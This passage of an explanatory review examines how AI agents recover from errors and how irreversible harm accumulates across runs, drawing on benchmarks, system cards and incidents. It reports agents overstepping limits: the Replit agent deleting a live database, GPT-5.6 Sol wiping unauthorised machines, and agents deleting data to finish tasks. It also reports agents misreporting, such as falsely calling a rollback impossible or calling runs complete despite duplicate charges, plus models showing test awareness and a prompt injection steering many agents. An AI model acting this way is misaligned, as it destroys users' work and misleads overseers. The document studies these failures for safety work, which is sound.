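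Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Rahman and colleagues found a marked mistake in only 23% of solved runs in their terminal data. The two datasets overlap because both draw on runs that Li and colleagues released, so much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as a mistake. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step, while Rahman and colleagues count only decisions that lead the task away from a solution.

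The choice has less effect on how often runs with an error still end in success. If every failed run in Zhao and colleagues' sample contains an error, agents solved the task in about 27% of runs with an error, compared with 19% in Rahman and colleagues' data. Because of the overlap, this support is only partly independent.

Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But in 92% of the successful runs, agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with only 37% of the failed runs, so feedback alone is not enough. Part of this gap may reflect task difficulty, since a clear error message is easier to act on when the task is easy.

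### Evidence that agents ignored

In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues also examined how agents responded to evidence of their mistakes in 95 failed multi-agent runs, most of which involved questions that require research. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

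Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs. None of the responses fully removed the error, but four removed part of it.

These numbers make recovery look rarer than it is, because Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, which leaves out any run that an agent saved by acting on the evidence. The finding that no response removed the error is close to true by definition, since the study looked for the earliest error whose effects lasted until the run failed. In some of the same runs, agents had repaired other errors before this one caused the failure.

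The annotation also has weaknesses. Claude labelled all the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no check of how well people would agree with its labels. They did compare its choices with human labels of the decisive step in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time. Many failures also had an outside cause. In 26 of the 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system in one of the source collections, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

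The study is more useful for explaining why repairs fail. Claude judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. Going back a few steps would not have given those agents a reason to change their beliefs, so they would probably have made the same mistake again.

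### Scout

Since agents often miss their own mistakes, Rahman and colleagues tested whether other models could find them. The best of six large models found the exact step where the first mistake occurred in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The models were often close, however. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%.

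Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or wrong. They first trained it on written explanations of the human labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate judgements. Most steps are correct, so a careless reward would have taught Scout to approve everything. On a failed run, the main part of the reward was therefore a product:

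$$R = R_c \times R_i$$

Here R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. A model that approves every step has an R_c of 1 and an R_i of 0, so the product is 0, while the average would be 0.5. Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. It could also find them in the science runs, a kind of work not included in its training.

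To improve agents' results, Rahman and colleagues had Scout score several finished attempts at each task and kept the one it rated highest.

| Test | Success with one attempt | Success when Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain on terminal tasks is large, but that test has only 89 tasks. On software tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 77.4% when it chose among the same attempts, so Scout leads it by about three tasks out of 500.

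Scout chooses among finished attempts and doesn't repair a bad one, so it can help only if at least one of the other attempts succeeded. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment, because choosing the best attempt doesn't undo what the others did, such as sending an email.

Rahman and colleagues suggest running a verifier during a task, so that an agent can stop and back out as soon as it makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not been trained for the job. It read the beginning of a run and judged whether the run was already past saving. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were past saving. It flagged fewer than 9% of failed runs before the agent reached the point from which it never recovered.

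## Undoing actions that have already taken effect

Recovery is simplest when a mistake has affected only the agent's own context or files it can edit, as with a false belief or a wrong line of code. Payments, emails and deletions are harder to repair because they take effect in systems that other people run, and someone may act on them before the agent notices the mistake. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated offer little evidence about repairing such effects, since in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

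Engineers have three main ways to limit the damage. Rollback restores a saved copy of an earlier state. Compensation offsets the first action with a second, such as a refund, although the bank statement still shows both payments. Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect. "Set the price to £20" is idempotent, but "raise the price by £2" is not.

A service can make almost any request idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result without acting again.

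### When a request gets no answer

Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a £1,200 bill and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent can't tell whether the bank made the payment or never received the request. If it tries again, it may pay twice, but if it gives up, the bill may stay unpaid.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from this kind of fault. They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. In every faulty run, the service carried out the request but its reply never reached the agent.

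Pairing normal runs with faulty ones separates the ability to do a task from the ability to recover. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs. When they did, they also succeeded in the matching faulty run only 46.7% of the time. A run that paid the bill twice counted as a failure, so the success rate partly measures the steps agents took to complete the task.

The 46.7% figure combines three recovery methods. The success rates below cover only tasks that the agent completed in the matching normal run, while the duplicate rates cover all faulty runs.

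| Recovery method | Faulty runs that succeeded | Faulty runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resend after any error | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Resend with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Resend, keeping a local record of past calls | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Keys helped only a little because three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised them. On those three, every run recovered without a duplicate. Three other tasks couldn't produce duplicates anyway, for example because the database rejected repeats of the same change. All the remaining duplicates came from the other six tasks, and every run on five of those produced one.

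Sah and colleagues then tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with every service recognising keys. Recovery rose from 33% to 97%, and the duplicates disappeared. The remaining failures came from the models' empty or invalid replies.

The headline gap therefore reflects retry methods and services more than the models' judgement. With the simplest method, which resends a failed call up to three times after any error, the newer models recovered only about 21% of the time, half as often as the small Llama models.

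Recovery also depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Resending the request let the newer models recover 78% of the time when the connection failed before the service had done anything. It never worked in four tasks where the fault could strike partway through a change. Checking the state before resending raised recovery in those tasks to 26%, but every success came from one task. In another, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked further work, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

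A lost reply also makes error messages misleading, because the error appears after the action has succeeded. Kraishan found that agents notice most faults that come with an error message. Responding to errors usually helps, but an agent that believes this one and tries again causes damage by repeating the action.

Keys can also fail when an agent changes the request between attempts. Wang and colleagues warn that a model writes each request afresh, so a retry may produce a different key. UndoBench computes its keys from the details of the call, so an email with one changed word would count as a new email. Kraishan's results suggest that this could happen often. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2% of runs, but they repeated exactly the same call in fewer than 2%. However, some of the calls to the same tool may have been separate steps rather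 than retries.

### Checking before trying again

An agent that can see the bank's records can do better by checking whether the payment went through before sending it again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested how well this works with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li told the agents to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action.

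| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, but reported a server error | Error | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

The leading models almost always handled a lost reply correctly because they checked the records first. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs. Removing the instruction to act exactly once raised the weaker models' duplicate rate on faults that a check could resolve from 29% to 51%, and the leading models' rate from 4% to 7%.

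These results look much better than UndoBench's, even though both studies include Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most likely reason is that Li let the models decide what to do after an error. When Li added software that automatically resent failed requests, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software had already duplicated actions before the model saw anything.

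Checking doesn't work when the first request is still on its way. The agent looks at the records, finds no payment and sends a second request, and then both go through. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate, because they didn't wait long enough. Nearly all of them were using services whose records were slow to update, and they waited for the documented delay. But they counted it from the error, and the delay only starts when the service acts, which was at a time they didn't know.

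Li proves that no amount of care solves this in general. Suppose an agent can only look at the records and resend, the service accepts no keys, and the agent always finishes the job within a time T when the first request was lost. To finish, it must resend by time T. Now suppose the first request wasn't lost, but takes effect δ after the timeout, and the records lag behind events by λ. If

$$\delta > T+\lambda$$

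then everything the agent sees up to time T is the same in both cases. It therefore resends in both, and in the second case the original request also takes effect. An agent that always resends within five minutes will pay twice whenever the first payment takes longer than five minutes plus the lag.

The proof does not apply when the delay has a known limit. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking succeeded 99% of the time. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84% success, and the average run took 50 minutes. Where every service accepted keys, agents succeeded 92% of the time in under a minute.

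Offering keys everywhere cut the duplicate rate across all the faults from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

Keys also prevent the duplicates in the last row of the table, where the agent made no mistake. Voting on each action before sending it, as MAKER does, wouldn't prevent them, because sending the request once was the right decision.

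Being able to check can make an agent less careful. Leading models produced duplicates in about 30% of runs when they could look up the result, but in only 13% when they could not. Without a lookup, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases, and the simulated operator always knew the correct answer. They trusted the lookup when they had one, even though the records couldn't yet show the first request. Li also tried a protective layer that notified the model that the layer would check before any request was repeated. One strong model, GPT-6 Sol, then asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

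In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the reports would rarely have found out about the duplicate. Li counted a duplicate even if the agent later compensated for it, reasoning that a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

These experiments show a limit to what better models can achieve, because the recovery rate r in the three-state model depends heavily on the services the agent uses, as well as on the agent. In Li's analysis of faults that a check could resolve, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. For late and repeated requests, they accounted for 8%, while the type of service accounted for 81%.

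### Rewinding the agent and its files

Rollback works best when one system controls everything that has to be restored. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a summary of what went wrong. The system restores the context and files to that point, adds the summary, and lets the agent continue.

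In one task, rewinding worked when repairing the mistake and starting again did not. The agent had to fix a program library for reading astronomical images, then make a catalogue of image files without changing six deliberately broken ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without rewinding made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting from the beginning restored the originals but discarded the finished library repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its library repairs and finished the task.

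Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
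| Restores both, but adds no summary | 51.2% |

Restoring the context alone was worse than not rewinding. Pakhomov and colleagues found the same problem in their grid experiment, where a clean history hid an error that was still in the grid. An agent that rewinds also needs the summary, because without it the agent has little reason to act differently.

Rewinding also helped runs that were already failing. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row and continued each one with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

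Rewinding probably helps less in ordinary work than it does on MettleBench. Many MettleBench tasks involve operations that the tools themselves can't reverse, such as rewriting a project's history, and rewinding should help most with those. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers made, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four more tasks out of 89.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't take back a network request, undo a call to an outside service, or restore the state of programs running elsewhere. If the agent rewinds to a point before it paid a bill, the payment still stands, but the restored context has no record of it. Unless the summary mentions the payment, the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues report that agents restored by current rollback systems repeat actions that had already taken effect, including payments.

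### A scale of reversibility

Many actions are harder to undo than a change to a private file but easier to undo than a sent email. Someone can undo them partly, or with some loss or extra effort. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Example | Suggested rule |
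|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a file | Act |
| R1 | Restoring a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Help from a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
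| R4 | Nothing can reverse or offset it | Emailing the payroll to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action is in R1 only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. If the backup belongs to a hosting company that restores data only on request, the action is in R3. If the mistake was to publish a confidential file, a backup doesn't help, because people who read the file will still know what it said after the published copy is deleted.

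Delay can also make an action harder to undo, even when the backup is perfect. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This removed the program's edit but also erased the second writer's work in every test. A merge that removed only the first edit kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, so a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

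In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created by mistake likewise deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a measure comparing only the final and starting states would have scored the rollback as perfect.

Cost is the hardest of these factors to put on a scale, and Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to give it a number. Their system looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. A person first lists which tools can reverse which others, and gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much to trust it. An exact reversal scores w, including one that works only under some condition, as long as the condition holds. Compensation that loses a share ℓ of the value scores w(1-ℓ). Irreversible actions and effects on outside parties score zero. If undoing the agent's actions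 takes several steps, the whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step u:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.8. With full trust in the entry, it would allow a booking with a 10% cancellation loss, which scores 0.9, and block one with a 25% loss, which scores 0.75. Because only the lowest-scoring step counts, ten bookings that would each lose 10% also score 0.9, although cancelling them all would cost ten times as much as cancelling one.

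In simulated customer service tests, POLAR raised the average score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of business. It helped weaker models with airline bookings, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.29 to 0.47. Stronger models often did worse, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. A gate that blocks risky actions also blocks useful ones, and this hurts stronger models more because more of their actions are correct. But the scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

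Both scales are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 are in R4. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. Their scale also would not have reduced the number of permission requests compared with a simple rule separating reading from writing. Applied to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, the scale would have triggered 1,904 requests, and the simple rule would have led to 1,895.

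### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software entrepreneurs. The database held contact details for business executives. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

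The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he was able to recover the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reported. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for recovering the data. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a Fast Company article saying that Replit was able to recover it. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page mentions "significant data loss" but also states that the agent's false claim delayed recovery. Lemkin's post is the best evidence that the data was recovered.

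The deletion was therefore a mistake that could be undone, although it looked like an irreversible violation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The main obstacle to recovery was a false belief about those backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent when it said the data couldn't be restored, the data could have stayed lost even though a rollback would have worked.

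An agent's report that it can't undo an action is thus weak evidence, just like its report that a task is complete. Fortune wrote that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and in either case someone had to test the rollback to find out whether it worked.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. In the three-state model, better rollback raises the recovery rate, while the other two changes make an agent less likely to damage live data.

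Other deletions have ended worse. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame'") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one and wiped its database. Backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly deleted a finished season weeks before its release, erasing months of work.

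A deletion command can look the same in all these cases, so a rule based only on the command can't tell them apart. Waghmare and Sufi's rules let an operator move some actions into R1, but only if the operator has specified what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. Before the agent acts, the software must also confirm that it has saved the copy. If it can't confirm this, the action goes back to its original class.

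## How irreversible harm adds up over many runs

A small risk of permanent damage in one run can become a large risk for a company that starts thousands of them. Estimating the risk requires checking both successful and failed runs for damage. Rahman and colleagues did this for all 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They used a keyword search to find suspicious actions and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge each one in the context of the whole run.

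Gemini flagged 65 unsafe actions, including 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible, and found that the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. One agent passed even though it had killed the process that was recording its own session.

Human annotators had labelled 54% of these steps as correct. They may have been following TRAVERSE's rule that a step is a mistake only if it leads the task away from a solution. Wiping a folder that the task doesn't need can bring the solution closer.

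In one run, an agent building a software project got the error "No space left on device". The error had damaged nothing, but the agent responded by deleting the largest directory it could find. It then finished the build, and the run counted as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

An endpoint measure counts this as a successful recovery because the agent removed an obstacle and completed the task, but the repair itself was the irreversible act. The three-state model treats the recovery rate r and the direct route to failure v as separate numbers, but here the same action contributed to both. Suppose an agent has to repair something after three in every 100 actions, and one repair in 1,000 permanently destroys something. Repairs alone then cause three irreversible violations per 100,000 actions. Many of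 the 65 unsafe actions happened in a similar way, when agents cleared files or freed resources to keep going late in a long run.

### From 65 actions to a rate per run

Rahman and colleagues don't report how many runs contain the 65 actions. About 49 of the actions were irreversible, so at most about 1.9% of runs contained an irreversible action. The share is lower if any run contained more than one.

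They do count runs among those that solved the task, but the answer depends heavily on the judge. One language model found an irreversible, destructive action in three solved runs and another found one in 14. Agents solved the task in about 1,151 runs, so the rate is either 0.26% or 1.2%. If p is the rate per run and runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 100 runs is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

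| Estimate | Share of runs affected | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved runs, lower count | 0.26% | 23% |
| Solved runs, higher count | 1.2% | 71% |
| All runs, with every irreversible action in a different run | 1.9% | 86% |

Runs are probably not independent, because runs on similar work tend to go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the 1.2% comes entirely from one operator in ten, whose agents work on nearly full disks and destroy something in 12% of runs. After 100 runs, almost all of those operators have lost something, so about 10% of all operators are affected instead of 71%. The average is still 1.2 damaged runs per 100, so it is a safer figure to quote than the chance of at least one damaged run.

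Neither figure carries over to other deployments. The agents used models from 2025, and the collection leaves out many short successful runs, which probably raises the rate. The terminal tasks also ran in sandboxes, which are restricted test environments. An agent may be more careless when nothing in its environment seems real, but a company's own servers contain more of value to lose.

More explicit instructions can make harmful actions much rarer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises that it had already failed to solve. In 60 of 499 samples, it took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in two of 500 samples.

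### A thousand runs of 200 actions

A rate per action can be calculated without knowing how many runs contain the 65 actions. The audited runs contain about 75,600 steps, so Gemini found an irreversible unsafe action about once every 1,500 steps. A careful operator would want a much lower rate. The table shows how low it has to be, assuming 1,000 runs of 200 actions each, with the same independent risk at every action.

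| Chance of a violation per action | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,500 | 133 | effectively certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 20 million | 0.01 | 1% |

An agent that repaired every repairable mistake would have the same chances, since only self-correction before the harmful step can lower them.

The lower rates are also hard to demonstrate. If the true rate were 3/n, an agent would get through n actions without a violation about 5% of the time, since

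$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-3}\approx 0.05$$

After n actions without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident only that the violation rate per action is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 20 million, the tester would need to observe 60 million actions without a violation, or 300,000 runs of 200 actions each.

### Why longer tasks need safer actions

An agent that recovers from its mistakes runs for longer, which gives it more chances to do permanent damage. Suppose a task takes 200 actions and the agent makes a harmless mistake in 1% of them. If it gives up at its first mistake, it takes 87 actions on average and finishes 13% of the time. If it can repair every mistake without extra actions, it always finishes, taking 200 actions. If the agent does irreversible harm once per 100,000 actions on average, the chance of at least one such harm in 1,000 runs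 is 58% when it gives up and 86% when it recovers.

The agent that recovers is safer per finished task, though. It causes two violations for every 1,000 tasks it finishes, compared with about 6.5 for the agent that gives up, which does a lot of risky work on tasks it never finishes. Recovery therefore reduces total harm if the amount of finished work stays the same. That amount will probably grow, since people give more and longer tasks to an agent that can finish them.

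To keep the risk per run constant, the rate of irreversible harm per action has to halve whenever runs double in length. METR found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If the number of actions per run grew as fast, the rate per action would have to fall about tenfold every year. The number of actions may well grow more slowly, because METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, and a single command can accomplish a lot.

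The rate per action can also rise as agents become more persistent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performed seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in simulations of internal coding work. OpenAI suspects that one cause was Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and it found that the effect could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence.

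In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. As with the full disk, a less persistent agent would have stopped and reported the problem.

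### Do newer models destroy less?

OpenAI's Codex models, which write software, were more likely to destroy data when they came across edits that a user had made during the run. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI describes training the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarding it for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's scores for avoiding destructive actions, which the consultancy site OwnYourAI reproduces, rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

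After the earlier improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of whether a model overwrites a user's changes. In July, OpenAI reported scores of 0.88 for GPT-5.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra cautious instructions, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead.

Results improved again with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without its default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The table gives the percentage of tests with each outcome.

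| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |

Sol took no destructive actions with the confirmation policy in place, and Astra took none even without it. But Astra still leaked data in 4.5% of tests with the policy, and a leak is as irreversible as a deleted file. The zeros also don't rule out a low rate of destructive actions, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests beside them. By the 3/n rule, no destructive actions in 500 tests would still be compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%. However, OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

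OpenAI also had Sol and Astra each regenerate the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At those rates, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 turns is 74% for Sol and 47% for Astra. Astra's chance rises to 71% over 2,000 turns, so doubling the number of turns nearly cancels its improvement over Sol.

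These flags are only a loose guide to irreversible harm. None of the four flagged Astra cases that OpenAI describes involved deleting anything, and one was about giving a recurring agent more permissions than it needed. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model showed this awareness left a similar gap in flags between them, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

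Progress at Anthropic hasn't been steady either. In June, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and rated it slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview. OpenAI's figures fell over the whole period, though they rose partway through, and they don't relate the rate to the growing length of tasks.

### A budget for irreversible loss

If each action still carries some risk, an operator can try to limit the total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes keeping one running total of irreversible harm for all of a company's agents. Before an action takes effect, software outside the agents' control estimates how much irreversible harm the action would cause and adds the estimate to the total. If the total would exceed a limit, the software blocks the action or refers it to a person.

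Mohammadi tests the idea on 50 simulated purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, while the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. A supplier's price alert gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. A cancelled order loses 25% of its value on average, but the loss varies, so the software deducts 52% of each order's value from the $250,000 budget. The actual loss exceeds 52% only one time in 20. A $15,000 order uses up $7,800 of the budget, and about 32 such orders exhaust it.

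When the software checked each order separately, it approved all of them, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 simulations, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The loss reached 48 times the limit with 1,000 agents. When the agents shared a budget, the loss stayed near 0.48 times the limit regardless of how many agents there were.

The factor of 48 comes mostly from Mohammadi making the fleet 20 times larger without changing the limit, since 20 times 2.4 is 48. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents might be able to tolerate a larger loss. But the problem with separate checks doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a check on one order at a time doesn't account for what the other agents have already spent.

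Stopping the agents once losses appear works less well than a budget, because by then the orders have gone through. In the simulation, losses reached 1.03 times the limit with a circuit breaker that detected them instantly, and 2.2 times with one that detected them late. But the budget also blocks useful work. It let through only 14% of the orders triggered by the price alert, and later routine orders had to wait for the budget to renew.

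How to set the charges remains unsolved. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of simulations. When it charged four times the correct amount, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed business. Even charges that are right for normal conditions can fail in a crisis. When the price alert also cut the recoverable share of an order from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of simulations, while the account still showed a safe total. Correcting the charges partway through helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately.

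Mohammadi also gives evidence that a shared cause can make many agents act alike. In records from AgentDojo, a set of tests that plant malicious instructions in material that agents read, a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same kind of outside action, even though they were working on different tasks. A shared cause like this can produce most losses within hours, instead of spreading them out over time as independent risks do.

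Harm from purchases is also easy to measure, since an order has a price. Measuring the harm from the deletion on the full disk would have required knowing that the directory held the only copy of the experiment and what weeks of computation were worth. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms that can't be measured on the same scale, such as lost data and damaged reputation, but the simulation doesn't test separate budgets.

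### Harms that can be contained or insured

A fair objection to calculating the chance of "at least one violation" is that it treats all violations alike. How much harm an action does is a separate matter from whether anyone can undo it. An agent that sends a customer an unwanted newsletter can't unsend it, but the mistake hardly matters. An average of two such messages per 1,000 runs would do trivial harm, even though the chance of at least one is 86%. Conversely, Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action someone can compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

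Containment can keep many of these harms small. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects users' reports of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting things without permission, including nearly every file on one person's Mac and another person's production database. In every case, the agent had full access to the computer and no sandbox. A sandbox would have prevented the agent from reaching those files, but a handful of reports can't show how often sandboxes fail.

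A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. The agent with the full disk deleted an experiment that was in the same sandbox. An agent whose job is to send email or pay suppliers also can't work entirely inside a sandbox, because its useful actions reach people outside it.

Insurance suits losses that are frequent, independent and easy to price, and some agent errors are like this. Rare, very large losses are harder to price. Suppose an agent causes two violations per 1,000 runs, and 99% of violations cost £1,000 while the other 1% cost £10 million. The true average cost is about £202 per run. But an operator who does 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of seeing no large loss, and would then estimate the cost at about £2 per run. An insurer with records from many operators could set a more accurate premium, unless a shared fault, such as a bad model update, hit most of its customers at once.

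Insurance also covers only harm that money can repair, and it usually pays the company that bought it. If an agent leaks the company's payroll, the policy may cover the legal costs, but the employees' salaries are still public.
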